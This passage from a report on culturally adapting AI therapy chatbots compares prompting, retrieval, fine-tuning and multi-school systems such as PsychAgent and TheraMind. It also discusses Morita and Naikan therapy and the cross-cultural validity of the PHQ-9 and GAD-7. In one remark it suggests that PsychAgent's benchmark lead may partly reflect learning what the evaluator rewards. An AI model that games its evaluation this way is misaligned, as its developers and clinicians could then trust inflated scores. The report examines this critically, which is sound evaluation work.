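| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.2 | 3.6 | 3.9 |

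The psychologists' own replies averaged 4.6. The full prompt therefore closed about half the gap between the models and the psychologists, and the examples alone accounted for at least half of that gain. Even without examples, the models wrote clear Bangla, scoring between 4.0 and 4.2 for clarity, but their replies were not well suited to the person reading them.

The comparison with the psychologists is rough, because they answered different cases from the models and revised their replies together. The judge is also least reliable in cases of self-destructive thoughts, where mistakes would do most harm. Its agreement with psychologists' ratings was 0.71 overall, where 1 is perfect, but 0.52 on cultural appropriateness in those cases. Even with the full prompt, 29% to 33% of the models' replies needed editing, such as replacing directive or clinical wording and adding coping strategies that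 made sense in Bangladesh.

The study is evidence that prompting can improve cultural fit. Each model answered a single message, so the study can't show whether the improvement would last through a conversation. It also doesn't test an adapted form of CBT, because the prompt asked for supportive advice in general.

### What each method can change

Another option is retrieval, in which the system searches a collection of documents and gives the model relevant passages before it replies. This might help because, according to *Knowledge-Graph Based Augmentation versus Retrieval Augmented Generation for Cultural-Related Question Answering* (Poulenard, Karmim and Barrière, 2026), facts about regions such as Latin America appear too rarely in training text for models to memorise them reliably. A chatbot could look up a local festival, a helpline or the rules on unpaid wages.

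A system can know a fact without knowing when it matters to a client. *Can Virtual Agents Care?* (2026) reports that people in both Vietnam and Australia preferred a wellbeing agent with retrieval, and concludes that the benefit does not depend on culture. The study had 21 participants across the two countries, so it could easily have missed a difference between them.

In local co-design, the people who will use a system help decide what it should do. For *YAQIN*, Zaraket and Mougenot (2026) interviewed seven Muslim women in Britain and seven experts before designing a chatbot that draws on Islamic ideas about the mind. One woman said that when she asked for help setting boundaries with her mother, she was told to move out, which she considered neither religiously right nor sensible. A developer who hadn't heard this might not think to write a rule about it.

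Four women and one expert then tried the chatbot and praised it. The planned system uses retrieval, but the version they tried did not, so they were praising a prompted model. Its replies combined empathy, some psychology, a reference to a commentary on the Quran and a question for reflection.

| Method | What it can change | What it tends to leave in place |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Tone, role, the questions the model asks and the explanation it offers | The model's knowledge and its habits |
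| Retrieval | The facts and texts available for a reply | The model's judgement about how to use them |
| Fine-tuning | What the model tends to say without being told | The assumptions in the training dialogues |
| Local co-design | The system's goals, its rules and how people reach it | The model itself, unless the team also uses another method |

Prompting is the sensible place to start, since a team can rewrite a prompt the same day a user objects to something. But models don't always follow their prompts. Demetry and colleagues cite a study in which ChatGPT, told to act as a multicultural therapist, went back to its usual advice. In the health benchmark by Varadarajan and colleagues, GPT-5.2 missed most of the norms that users followed, even when the prompt stated them.

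Fine-tuning could in principle change those habits, but it requires good local dialogues. The South African project shows the risks of having to make them from Western ones.

Co-design can also reveal needs unrelated to the model's wording. *Relational Mediators* (2025) is based on interviews with marginalised clients and therapists in China, where therapy records can affect other parts of a person's life. The participants wanted recommendations vouched for by peers, respect for indirect communication, and control over what they disclosed. Training a model on Chinese dialogues would not determine who can read the transcripts.

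### Does adaptation leave the important part unchanged?

Critics could object that these adaptations keep the part of the therapy that most needs changing, its core principles. *The methods and outcomes of cultural adaptations of psychological treatments* reviewed 20 trials, and every team had deliberately kept them to stay faithful to the original treatment. The team behind the programme for Turkish migrants chose Bernal's framework partly because it preserves the core of CBT. On this view, a chatbot adapted with politer wording and a proverb would still tell the eldest son that his thinking is the problem.

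This objection applies even to the Ubuntu version. Asking how his family would see the situation adds new evidence, but that evidence is still used to test a thought, and the exercise is still judged by whether the thought changes.

One argument against replacing CBT's account of distress is that the account may be the reason CBT works. Researchers have tested treatments based on it in hundreds of trials. A team that replaces it has an untested treatment, and clients could be worse off with an explanation that feels familiar but doesn't help them recover. Someone who believes that suffering is fated and must be endured might gain a lot from hearing, for the first time, that what they do each day affects how they feel.

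The evidence from human therapists only partly supports this reply. Therapies with quite different accounts of distress work about equally well for depression, and Problem Management Plus helped people in Peshawar without any cognitive restructuring. CBT's particular account is therefore unlikely to be essential for everyone. It seems harder to do without an explanation the client finds believable and that gives them a reason to do something useful.

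One way to adapt a system may be to separate the explanation a client hears from the steps the client takes. This is easy to study in software because developers can vary the explanation while holding the steps constant, which human therapists can hardly do. But the explanation can change only so far before the treatment changes too. If an eldest son comes to believe that silence in the family is making him ill, and the treatment is to end the silence, the chatbot is delivering something close to family therapy and would need the evidence and safeguards of that approach.

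Deep adaptation also doesn't guarantee better results. Forane and colleagues cite a review of digital programmes by Spanhel and colleagues, which found that adaptation can make people more willing to use a programme but does not consistently improve their symptoms. Forane and colleagues argue that engagement has to come first in South Africa, where stigma keeps people away from help. That is a fair reason to adapt, provided that continued use isn't treated as evidence of improvement.

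### Who decides what a culture values?

Every deep adaptation requires someone to state what a group of people believes, and the people who could credibly do so often disagree. Because the census shows that most South Africans are Christian, Forane and colleagues assumed that the client probably was too and told Karabo to use scripture where appropriate. The psychologists gave the Bible verses a low rating, and one said they would generally keep religious comments out of their practice. The researchers attributed these responses partly to Western, secular professional norms.

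That is hard to accept, because all three psychologists work in South Africa and the paper describes two of them as grounded in African psychology. If we treat their approval of the proverbs as evidence, we should do the same with their disapproval of the verses. Otherwise no reviewer could show that the researchers had misjudged the culture.

Zaraket and Mougenot warn that a chatbot may misread scripture or draw people away from the religious scholars their community trusts. A developer can prompt a model to quote the Quran, but that doesn't give it the religious authority to say what a verse requires of a particular woman.

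Involving community members helps, but they can't speak for the whole community. The seven women in the British interviews were mostly students, with an average age of 22, and the researchers recruited interviewees through community networks and university events. The women's objection to advice about moving out is a good reason for a chatbot not to suggest it casually, but a rule against ever suggesting it could trap a woman whose family is violent. Some people also want some distance from the values of the majority in their group, as Mina did in South Korea.

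Different people therefore need a say over different things. Local users can judge well whether an example is insulting or a suggestion impossible. Clinicians should be able to overrule a custom when someone is in danger. Clients are the best judges of what they themselves value, and Forane and colleagues now recommend letting users turn on faith-based guidance themselves.

Even that solution makes the cultural assumption that the client is the person who decides. The eldest son might prefer his father or an imam to choose. A chatbot can ask whose advice he would want before making a decision like this, and help him seek it. It should also let him change his mind later without explaining himself to either of them.

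## Can one system combine several schools, including non-Western ones?

A system that uses CBT adapted for a new culture still has only one theory of distress. Developers could instead give it several, including some from outside the West. Many human therapists already combine schools, and psychologists have argued for decades about how to do it without confusing the client.

### Four ways to combine schools

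Some therapists borrow whichever technique has the best evidence for a problem, without accepting the theory behind it. The American psychologist Arnold Lazarus defended this approach, known as technical eclecticism. Others merge theories into a new one. In Britain, Anthony Ryle created cognitive analytic therapy, which uses both cognitive and psychodynamic ideas to explain patterns that recur in a client's relationships. A more cautious option is assimilative integration, in which a therapist keeps one home theory and adds techniques from other schools. A therapist can also build the treatment around the factors common to most schools.

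Each of these would lead to a different system. The examples are for the eldest son.

| Form of integration | What the system would need | What it might do for the eldest son | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical eclecticism | A library of techniques, with evidence on whom each one helps | Use problem-solving for the debt and a breathing exercise for his chest | Nothing connects the exercises |
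| Theoretical integration | One merged theory, and training dialogues based on it | Explain how the family's silence and his sense of failure feed each other | The merged theory needs its own trials |
| Assimilative integration | A CBT system with a few added techniques | Ask about his sister, then use what he learns to test his thought | Borrowed techniques may lose their purpose |
| Common factors | Ways to build trust, agree on an explanation and follow progress | Ask what he thinks is wrong and base the plan on his answer | It can slide into reassurance |

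Fine-tuning a model on a thousand CBT dialogues and a thousand psychodynamic ones would not produce any of these, because no dialogue would show a therapist using both schools. The model would learn two ways of talking but not when to use each.

### PsychEval: five schools, one country

PsychEval, the dataset by Pan and colleagues, sets out what each school does more fully than most. The researchers started with 369 case reports from Chinese psychology journals, each based on real counselling. They also used textbooks and clinical guides to compile lists of skills. These lists group skills into broad strategies and specific skills that a counsellor can use in a single reply, with notes on when to use each specific skill.

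| School | Cases | Broad skills | Specific skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBT | 148 | 103 | 1,368 |
| Psychodynamic | 50 | 210 | 1,144 |
| Humanistic-existential | 50 | 136 | 752 |
| Postmodernist | 50 | 72 | 459 |
| Behavioural | 43 | 156 | 854 |
| Integrative | 28 | None listed | None listed |
| Total | 369 | 677 | 4,577 |

The postmodernist group includes solution-focused therapy, in which the client looks for times when the problem was absent and builds on them.

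GPT-5 then wrote a full course of counselling for each case. Before each session, it picked skills that suited the stage of treatment. Before each of the counsellor's replies, it wrote private reasoning about the client's state, the relationship, the skill to use and the tone. After each session, it summarised the session, updated the client's profile and planned the next meeting. This produced 2,798 sessions, an average of 7.6 per case, which move from assessment through treatment to relapse prevention.

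CBT accounts for 40% of the dataset's cases and integrative therapy for less than 8%. The integrative cases are the only ones meant to show a counsellor combining schools, and the only ones without a skill list. The dataset is therefore much better suited to teaching five schools separately than to teaching when to move from one to another.

In PsychEval, Pan and colleagues score each school by its own standards. A language model rates CBT sessions on the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale and psychodynamic sessions on a checklist that covers insight into unconscious conflicts, so a good psychodynamic session would no longer lose points for failing to challenge a thought. But some of the scales fit their school poorly. PsychEval rates postmodernist therapy on a motivational interviewing scale. *PsychAgent* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reuses the scales, but applies that one to behavioural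 therapy and rates postmodernist therapy on a scale from emotion-focused therapy. Several researchers worked on both papers, so even people who know the benchmark well seem unsure what good practice in these two schools looks like.

PsychEval's dialogues scored 9.19 for CBT competence, while those in CACTUS, the large English CBT dataset, scored 1.41. (These are not the scale's usual totals out of 66.) The comparison favours PsychEval because its counsellor has seven or eight sessions to show a skill, while the counsellor in CACTUS has one. The simulated clients' depression scores also fell from session to session, but GPT-5 wrote both sides of the dialogue from a plan based on the published case, so the improvement was largely scripted. Pan and colleagues add that published cases underrepresent acutely suicidal and highly resistant clients, for whom the choice of approach may matter most.

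PsychEval covers five schools of therapy, but all five began in Europe or North America, and all its cases are Chinese, as the researchers acknowledge. A system trained on its dialogues could offer the woman who turned down the job several explanations of her guilt. If she is Chinese, the examples it learned from might include families like hers. But it would have learned little about how a family in Lahore would respond to any of those explanations.

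### Changing therapy between sessions

Some developers have built the choice of school into the system, because a dataset doesn't show which school a client needs. *TheraMind* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, which uses DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose Chinese model, without modifying it. During a session, the system classifies the client's emotion, how strong it is, and whether the client is cooperating or resisting. It uses this to choose a type of reply, such as reflecting a feeling or inviting a new perspective. It also looks up relevant moments from earlier sessions.

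The choice of therapy comes after the session. One step scores how well the therapy worked, and another reads the score and the transcript and decides whether to continue or switch. In symbols, if *T* is the therapy, *H* the transcript and *E* the score for session *k*, then

*T*ₖ₊₁ = select(*T*ₖ, *H*ₖ, *E*ₖ)

A language model decides when to switch approaches, without a fixed score cutoff. It might move a client who isn't engaging with CBT exercises to a more client-centred approach even if the score was moderate.

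Hu and colleagues tested TheraMind on 100 simulated clients based on Chinese counselling reports, with six sessions each. The table shows average ratings from 0 to 3.

| Quality | DeepSeek-V3 alone | TheraMind | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence across sessions | 2.16 | 2.86 | 0.70 |
| Fit with the stage of therapy | 2.47 | 2.89 | 0.42 |
| Empathy | 2.59 | 2.98 | 0.39 |
| Flexibility in changing strategy | 2.10 | 2.29 | 0.19 |

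Flexibility improved least, although switching between schools should affect it most. The researchers nevertheless say the flexibility score confirms that adaptive therapy selection works. Remembering the client seems to have helped more than changing schools did. When the full system was compared with versions that each lacked one part, it won 75% of comparisons with the version that had no memory, but only 67% with the version that could not select a therapy.

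It is also unclear whether people gave the main ratings, because the paper attributes them to trained annotators in one place and calls them automatic in another. In a separate comparison of 20 cases, human judges preferred TheraMind to plain DeepSeek-V3 70% of the time. None of these results shows whether clients who switched did better than they would have without switching.

PsychAgent, Yang and colleagues' system, changes its skills more than its school of therapy. Its skills form a tree that branches by school, then by stage of treatment, then into broad and specific skills. Before each session it plans goals from its memory of the client, and during the session it chooses a specific skill for each reply. In training, the researchers had it run every session eight times with a simulated client, and a language model scored the eight versions. They added the best one to the client's history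 and used it in the next round of training.

PsychAgent scored 7.91 on the scales specific to each school, compared with 7.74 for Qwen3-Max, the best general model in the test, and 6.94 for TheraMind. Its lead was much larger on the scales shared by all schools, where it scored 7.32, compared with 5.88 for Qwen3-Max and 6.25 for TheraMind. Some of that lead may come from learning what the evaluation method scores highly, since the training rewards followed the same method as the test. Two graduate students with training in psychology also ranked PsychAgent first across 522 dialogues, which makes it less likely that the training rewards explain the whole lead. However, the clients in these dialogues were simulated, so the rankings don't show whether PsychAgent helps real people feel better.

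After training, only 0.6% of PsychAgent's turns combined skills from different schools, but Yang and colleagues found similar sequences of steps in several schools, such as setting a goal and then assigning a practice task. They see this as the reuse of general principles. Their examples suggest that the system may instead be using CBT methods in cases labelled as other schools. In a case labelled psychodynamic, the counsellor assigned daily breathing practice and a simplified ABC record, a CBT worksheet for events, beliefs and consequences. In a humanistic-existential case, the counsellor turned the client's wish for better sleep into a measurable target with a log.

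Either exercise might help, and human therapists borrow them too. But if the system sets a target and a worksheet under every school, it offers less choice than its five labels suggest. The judge may have rewarded concrete steps regardless of school, though the researchers did not test this.

### Mixing schools in a single reply

Chen, Ming and colleagues (2024), in *Mixed Chain-of-Psychotherapies for Emotional Support Chatbot*, tried to mix schools at a finer scale. They took 300 real counselling dialogues in Chinese and asked ChatGPT to analyse each client message from three points of view:

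- The CBT analysis covered the event, the client's thoughts and beliefs, and what the client did.
- The person-centred analysis covered emotion and self-awareness.
- The solution-focused analysis covered goals, resources, exceptions to the problem and possible actions.

They then fine-tuned a small Chinese model to write an analysis before each reply. Their system, PsyMix, learned from all three kinds of analysis, while comparison versions each learned from only one. Sixteen volunteers read 12 dialogues and rated possible replies to 348 client messages on a scale of 1 to 5, based on how comfortable they felt and how much they wanted to continue.

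| Source of the reply | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Human counsellor | 3.58 |
| PsyMix (three schools) | 3.12 |
| CBT analysis only | 3.04 |
| Person-centred analysis only | 2.99 |
| Solution-focused analysis only | 2.96 |
| Fine-tuned without analysis | 2.81 |
| ChatGPT with a counsellor prompt | 2.73 |

The mixed version scored only 0.08 higher than the CBT version, while writing any analysis at all added between 0.15 and 0.23. Human counsellors still scored much higher. The mixed version was also trained on three analyses for every reply, so it may have benefited as much from more training examples as from a broader range of theory.

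A deeper limitation of the training method is that the three analyses of a message all led to the same reply, the one the human counsellor had written. The model therefore learned three justifications for one response, and never saw a case where CBT and person-centred therapy would have the counsellor say different things. PsyMix may understand clients a little better as a result, but it can't have learned from this how to choose between schools that disagree.

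Dividing the work between several AI agents doesn't necessarily add theories either. *Structure Matters* (2026) compared three chatbots that delivered the same treatment, the Self-Attachment Technique, to real users over eight days. Users found the version with several agents, each matched to a stage of the therapy, more natural and human-like than a single agent with the same knowledge and prompts. If people prefer a system with one agent per school, its developer should therefore test it against an equally elaborate system that uses only one school.

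### Morita therapy

All the systems described so far combine Western schools. Morita therapy is one of the best-documented non-Western schools. The psychiatrist Shoma Morita developed it in Japan in 1919 for inpatients with anxiety and related conditions. Therapists now also use it with outpatients, and *Optimising the acceptability and feasibility of novel complex interventions* reports that it has spread to places including China, Russia, Rwanda and North America.

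Morita held that anxiety expresses a healthy wish, the "desire to live". Someone who fears illness wants to be well, and someone who fears embarrassment wants other people's respect. The anxiety becomes a problem when the person tries to get rid of it. They watch for it, which makes it more noticeable, and then fight it harder. Morita therapists call this preoccupation *toraware*. The alternative is *arugamama*, accepting things as they are while getting on with what needs doing.

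Morita therapy differs from CBT in its goal as well as its methods. Yokoyama, Yamaichi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Single-arm feasibility trial of manualized outpatient morita therapy for panic disorder* that it does not aim to eliminate symptoms. A Morita patient takes a train because she wants to get somewhere, though it may look like a CBT exposure exercise. Acceptance and commitment therapy also teaches acceptance, but unlike Morita therapy, it does not explain anxiety as a sign of the desire to live.

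A Morita therapist might tell the eldest son that his chest tightens because he wants to look after his family. His own explanation is that people depend on him, which is closer to the therapist's than to the idea that he is misinterpreting a smaller payment. In this approach, he would ring his mother and then cook his dinner without having to dispute the guilt or wait for his chest to relax.

Morita therapy is interesting in theory, but the evidence that it works is weak. A Cochrane review by Wu, Yu and colleagues (2015), *Morita therapy for anxiety disorders in adults*, found only small Chinese studies with a considerable risk of bias. It rated the evidence as very low quality and drew no conclusion about whether the therapy works. *Modified Morita Therapy for Treating Hospitalized Patients with Depression* later reported that two groups of patients improved, and the group receiving modified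 Morita therapy improved more.

Yokoyama and colleagues treated ten Japanese patients who had panic disorder and agoraphobia, a fear of places that are hard to leave. Nine attended all 12 sessions, and the tenth stopped early because they had already improved. Six months after treatment, the average score for panic and agoraphobia had fallen from 23.0 to about 10. The study had no control group and some patients were also taking medication, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the therapy. The researchers note that no randomised trial has tested Morita therapy for panic disorder. MedPath's *A randomised controlled trial of outpatient Morita therapy for clients with anxiety* lists a Japanese trial that aims to recruit 140 people with anxiety or obsessive-compulsive conditions.

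Researchers have also tested Morita therapy in Britain. Sugg, Richards and Frost (2016), in *Morita therapy for depression and anxiety (Morita Trial)*, planned a pilot because the approach was untested in the UK and contrasts sharply with established Western therapies. Sugg, Richards and Frost (2018) then compared Morita therapy plus usual care with usual care alone among depressed adults in Devon. About two thirds of the Morita group recovered, compared with 30% of the others. The trial had only 68 participants and was designed to test whether a larger one was feasible. Still, the result is a reason not to choose a therapy by a client's nationality, because clients in either Britain or Japan may find Morita's explanation or CBT's more convincing.

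### Naikan

Naikan, which means "looking within", is another Japanese method. Ishin Yoshimoto, a businessman and devout Buddhist, developed it in the 1940s from a much harsher religious practice. In its intensive form, a client spends about a week sitting quietly and reviewing relationships one at a time, usually starting with their mother. They answer three questions about each person:

- What did I receive from this person?
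- What did I give in return?
- What trouble did I cause them?

A guide visits every hour or two and listens to the answers without interpreting them. Naikan leaves out a fourth question, what trouble the other person caused, because its practitioners think people already spend enough time on it. The practice aims to give people gratitude and a more accurate view of what they owe others.

Controlled evidence for Naikan is scarce. Japanese prisons have used it for decades, but prisoners who volunteer for a week of self-examination may already be less likely to reoffend. In a randomised trial published in 2015, researchers in Shanghai added Naikan to standard treatment for people with schizophrenia and reported better results over a year. The trial provides little evidence about whether Naikan helps with worry or depression.

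A chatbot could ask Naikan's three questions in five minutes, but it would leave out the week of silence and the person who comes to listen. The questions could also do harm. The eldest son already spends his evenings thinking about what he owes his family, and a woman whose father beat her could come away with a list of the trouble she had caused him. Naikan starts from an interdependent view of the self, which critics say CBT lacks, but that doesn't make it safe for everyone who holds that view.

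### Counselling from the Bhagavad Gita

Religious traditions also offer counsel. In the Bhagavad Gita, a Hindu scripture, the warrior Arjuna is overcome with grief on a battlefield because he must fight his own relatives. Krishna teaches him that the soul does not die, and that he should do his duty without being attached to its results. A counsellor could use the second teaching with the eldest son, who can control what he sends but not his employer's decisions. But its emphasis on duty could put pressure on the woman who turned down the job.

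Most trials have tested spiritual therapies as a group rather than counselling based on this text. *Spiritual-LLM* (Kapuriya, Shukla et al., 2025) cites a meta-analysis of 23 randomised trials in which spiritually based therapies worked moderately better than standard treatments for patients with strong spiritual affiliations. The benefit may depend on that affiliation, so the finding doesn't support quoting scripture to everyone.

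Kapuriya and colleagues used the Gita to build a training dataset for chatbots. Experts from ISKCON, the Hare Krishna movement, helped choose verses, which the team sorted by emotion. For each message in an existing set of emotional support dialogues, GPT-4o identified the user's emotion, chose a verse whose commentary described a similar situation, and wrote a reply based on that verse. The dataset has 10,729 spiritual replies and 4,849 ordinary ones.

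The type of reply, not the user's religion, determined whether it would be spiritual. Replies that validated a feeling could draw on the Gita, and those that suggested practical options usually did not. One person in the dataset is lonely after moving to a new city and has already tried clubs and events. A model trained on the dataset advised them to see Krishna's energy everywhere, and the researchers list this as a failure because it gave no help with meeting people. The advice would also confuse a user from another religion, such as a Catholic.

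Three language models judged the trained chatbots. Training improved spiritual insight in every chatbot, but improved relevance to the user's question in only 5 of 13. Human experts also checked samples of the dataset, and their agreement was low, with a kappa of 0.25 for the choice of verse and 0.26 for the replies. Experts can agree that a reply is bad, so these figures are not evidence that the replies suit the users, although Kapuriya and colleagues treat them as such. They did not test the system with patients, and they say such testing is still necessary.

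The project also presents one movement's interpretation of the Gita as the meaning of the text itself. Hindus have disagreed about the text for centuries, and Gandhi read its battle as a struggle within each person. The South African team that added Ubuntu and Bible verses to CBT also had to speak for a tradition whose members disagree.

### One thought, three responses

A system that combines several schools also has to choose between them when they conflict. Suppose the woman who turned down the job writes that a good daughter would have taken it.

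A CBT therapist would challenge the thought, perhaps by asking the woman what else makes someone a good daughter and whether she would judge a friend this way. An acceptance-based or Morita therapist would leave the thought alone and encourage her to ring her mother while it still bothers her. A psychodynamic therapist would interpret the thought, perhaps as part of her old fear of losing anyone she says no to.

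A system that used all three in one evening would give her contradictory tasks. Challenging a thought means examining whether it is true, while accepting it means no longer treating that question as urgent. If she spends ten minutes weighing evidence and the system then tells her to stop arguing with her mind, she could reasonably conclude that she did the first exercise badly. Checking a thought first and then learning to live with what remains is a coherent plan, but going back to dispute the thought whenever it hurts would undo the acceptance.

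A system that combines several schools has to choose among them for each client, and trials rarely show which one will suit a given client. On average, the main schools do about equally well for depression. Sugg, Frost and Richards, in *Personalising psychotherapies for depression using a novel mixed methods approach*, argue that current quantitative methods are unlikely to guide such choices for "hundreds of years". They propose combining outcome data with detailed interviews to find out why a therapy suited some patients and not others. A rule based only on trial evidence would also always reject Morita therapy, which has had few good trials.

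Choosing an approach by client preference is more practical and brings a modest benefit. But people can't choose an approach they have never heard of, and someone with panic attacks may prefer the reassurance that keeps the panic going. Leaving the choice to the model is worse, because models tend to repeat the same technique whatever the client's problem.

A reasonable rule would combine these considerations in a fixed order:

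1. If the client may be in danger, deal with that before choosing any approach.
2. Find out what happened, and whether facts could settle the thought. Her parents may have said that she is a bad daughter, or she may be guessing.
3. If one treatment is clearly better for the problem, recommend it and say why.
4. Otherwise, describe two or three explanations in plain words and ask which fits, or whose advice she would want first.
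5. Follow one approach for an agreed number of sessions, and decide in advance what would count as progress.
6. Review the result with her, and explain any change of approach.

This is closest to the common-factors form of integration, because it relies on an explanation the client believes and tasks that follow from it, and it doesn't require a prediction that nobody can yet make. Its weak point is the fourth step, where a model could describe the approach it is biased towards more attractively than the others. Developers could write the descriptions in advance with a practitioner of each school.

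### How soon to switch

The fifth step matters because a single session is weak evidence of whether a therapy suits the client. In a constructed example, a suitable therapy produces a good session 70% of the time and an unsuitable one 40% of the time. The system can switch therapies after any of the first five sessions.

| Rule | Chance of leaving a suitable therapy | Chance of leaving an unsuitable therapy |
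|---|---|---|
| Switch after one bad session | 83% | 99% |
| Switch after two bad sessions in a row | 27% | 74% |

The impatient rule removes nearly everyone from the wrong therapy, but also most people from the right one, because their chance of five good sessions in a row is 0.7⁵, or 17%. The patient rule wrongly removes far fewer people, but it leaves about a quarter of badly matched clients in the wrong therapy. Which rule is better depends on how bad a wasted month is and whether the system has a better therapy to offer.

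A system that combines several schools of therapy and scores every session by the client's mood would abandon some schools for working as intended. Exposure therapy often makes people feel worse before they feel better, a psychodynamic session that upsets a client may be the one that helps, and Morita therapy doesn't aim to lower anxiety. It would be fairer to track something every school should eventually improve, such as whether the client sleeps, works and talks to their family.

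### Whether to include traditions with weak evidence

Mixing schools can make therapy incoherent, which is a good reason to limit how many a system uses with one client. It's a weaker reason to limit how many the system can offer, since a clinic can employ a CBT therapist and a Morita therapist without confusing patients.

Weak evidence is a more serious objection. A company that offers Naikan to people with depression would be testing it on them, and a familiar or sacred origin could make clients trust it more than they should. But trials are lacking partly because of what researchers have chosen to fund, and leaving these methods out of every system would keep the evidence weak. The evidence for chatbots built on language models is limited too. A fair policy would hold both to the same standard, starting any new method in a monitored trial where clients know it is experimental and can choose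 an established one instead.

Communities can also lose something when developers borrow their healing practices. A company could copy a practice from published fieldwork, remove the parts that don't work on a phone, and sell the result without asking anyone who practises it. Trials have found that mindfulness, which American clinicians adapted from Buddhist meditation in the 1970s, helps many people, but some Buddhists object that it has lost its ethical purpose. The risk is greater for Indigenous peoples because outsiders have often taken their land and knowledge, and some ceremonies are not meant for outsiders. Under the CARE principles, which Indigenous data experts published in 2019, data about Indigenous peoples and their knowledge should benefit the community and remain under its authority.

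Leaving a tradition out also disadvantages people, mainly those who already get the least from these systems. Umar in Nigeria had hardly any therapists nearby, and prayer was the familiar first source of help. A chatbot can ask what he already does when he is troubled, support it if it is safe, and help him contact someone in his community, all without leading prayer itself. This borrows much less from his religion than training a model on its texts would.

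When a community wants its practice in a system, the technical design affects how much control the community keeps. If the system retrieves the teachings from a collection of documents, the community can correct or withdraw them later. If developers fine-tune a model on the teachings, removing them may mean retraining from an earlier version, and copies others have downloaded will still contain them.

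## Does a questionnaire score mean the same thing in two cultures?

Suppose a company tests the same CBT chatbot in Germany and Rwanda, and depression scores fall by six points in Germany and four in Rwanda. The chatbot may have helped the Germans more, or both groups may have improved equally and the questionnaire registered the change differently. The scores alone can't show which explanation is right, so researchers have to check that the questionnaire measures depression the same way in both countries before they can tell whether the chatbot works across cultures.

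This research relies mainly on two short questionnaires, the PHQ-9 for depression and the GAD-7 for anxiety. Respondents rate how often they have had certain problems in the past two weeks, from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"). The PHQ-9 has nine questions and a maximum score of 27, and the GAD-7 has seven and a maximum of 21. A total of 10 or more on either usually counts as a reason to look further.

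### Linguistic, conceptual and functional equivalence

Linguistic equivalence means that the words keep their meaning in translation. *The effect of the cultural formulation interview on therapeutic working alliance*, the protocol for a trial with migrant patients, describes a mistranslation in an Arabic questionnaire about the therapeutic alliance. Two questions translated "problem" with a word that means "defect". A client who gets on well with her therapist might still reject a question about her defects.

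Conceptual equivalence means that the idea behind a question has the same meaning in both cultures, which even a perfect translation can't guarantee. One PHQ-9 item asks about feeling like a failure or having let oneself or one's family down. In someone with few duties to relatives, that feeling often reflects low self-worth. An eldest son who has had to send less money home might answer "nearly every day" because he can't meet a real obligation to his family.

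Functional equivalence means that a score does the same job equally well. One job of the PHQ-9 is to pick out people who probably have depression, and the best cut-off for this varies a good deal:

- Across eight studies of Spanish versions, it ranged from 5 to 12, according to *Validity of the Spanish-Language Patient Health Questionnaires 2 and 9*.
- *Psychiatric health of Icelandic adults 40 years or older* cites best cut-offs of 11 and 12 in Iceland.
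- Among Rwandan patients with epilepsy, thresholds of 5 and 7 worked best in *Validity, reliability and cut-offs of the Patient Health Questionnaire-9*.

Culture is only one possible reason, since these studies also differed in their patients. Whatever the reason, the consequences can be serious. *Validity and item response theory properties of the Patient Health Questionnaire-9* recommends a cut-off of 9 for clinics in Mozambique, where it correctly ruled out depression in 93.5% of patients without it but identified only 46.5% of those who had it. A chatbot that referred people on this score alone would miss more than half of the patients with depression.

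### What an answer consists of

Psychologists test whether a questionnaire works the same way in two groups with a simple model of each answer:

item score = intercept + loading × true level + error

The true level is how depressed the person is, which nobody can observe directly. The intercept is the expected score when the true level is zero. The loading is how much the expected score rises when the true level rises by one unit. Error covers everything else that affects the score, such as a noisy neighbour who kept the person awake the night before they answered a question about sleep.

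A questionnaire has measurement invariance when people with the same true level of what it measures get the same expected score, whatever their group. Researchers test for this in steps, each adding a requirement.

| Level | What must match across groups | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | The number of underlying factors and the items that belong to each | The structure of the questionnaire, but not its scores |
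| Metric | The loadings as well | How depression relates to other things, and how much it changes |
| Scalar | The intercepts as well | Average levels of depression |

At each step, researchers force the relevant numbers to be equal across the groups and check whether the model fits the data noticeably worse. If it does, they can let the items causing the problem differ and continue with the rest. *Are comparisons of mental disorders between Chinese and German students possible?* (Zhou, Xu and Rief, 2020) accepts this partial invariance if at least two items per factor still match. A statistician can then use the model to compare the groups fairly, but a chatbot that only adds up nine answers doesn't correct for the items that differ.

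### How a small bias changes the result

If people in one group score an average of 0.5 points higher on each of three PHQ-9 items than equally depressed people in another group, and the same on the other six, their expected total is 1.5 points higher. Someone with an expected total of 9 in the second group would have an expected total of 10.5 in the first, which is over the usual cut-off.

If the comparison group's scores follow a bell curve with an average of 7 and a standard deviation of 5, about 27% of the group score 10 or more. If everyone scored 1.5 points higher without being more depressed, the share would be about 38%.

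A before-and-after comparison can remove this bias. In the constructed example below, each item in the comparison group starts from zero and has a loading of 0.5. Clients in every group start treatment at a true level of 3 and finish at 1.

| Group | Score before | Score after | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison group | 13.5 | 4.5 | 9.0 |
| Three items run 0.5 higher | 15.0 | 6.0 | 9.0 |
| Three items have a loading of 0.3 | 11.7 | 3.9 | 7.8 |

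The extra 1.5 points are present both before and after treatment, so they cancel when the researcher subtracts one score from the other. If *τ* is the intercept, *λ* is the loading, and *θ*₁ and *θ*₂ are the true levels before and after treatment, then (*τ* + *λθ*₁) − (*τ* + *λθ*₂) = *λ*(*θ*₁ − *θ*₂). The loading remains, which is why clients in the last row improved as much as the others but their scores fell by 1.2 points less. A researcher running a trial would wrongly conclude that the treatment helped them less.

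A constant bias cancels out when the final score is subtracted from the starting score, but it still affects recovery cutoffs and percentage changes. Many trials count a client as recovered when the PHQ-9 falls below 5. The average client in the comparison group ends at 4.5 and counts as recovered, while the average client in the second row ends at 6.0 and does not. The percentage fall also differs, at 67% in the comparison group and 60% in the second row.

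The bias also has to stay constant during treatment, and therapy might change it. A CBT chatbot teaches people to notice and name feelings, so a client who used to report only headaches may start to report sadness as well. Her score could then rise even as her health improves. *Depressive symptomatology in Brazil* found that the PHQ-9 worked the same way in survey data from each year between 2020 and 2023, but answering a survey, unlike therapy, doesn't teach people new words for distress.

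### What studies of the PHQ-9 and GAD-7 find

The structure of both questionnaires usually holds across countries. The intercepts are less dependable, although the resulting bias in total scores is often small.

Zhou and colleagues compared 413 Chinese students with 416 German students. Both questionnaires reached partial scalar invariance. The Germans had a higher raw average on the GAD-7 (6.23 against 5.38), but the groups did not differ in anxiety when the researchers compared them using the model. Someone using only the raw scores could have reported a national difference in anxiety that the model did not support.

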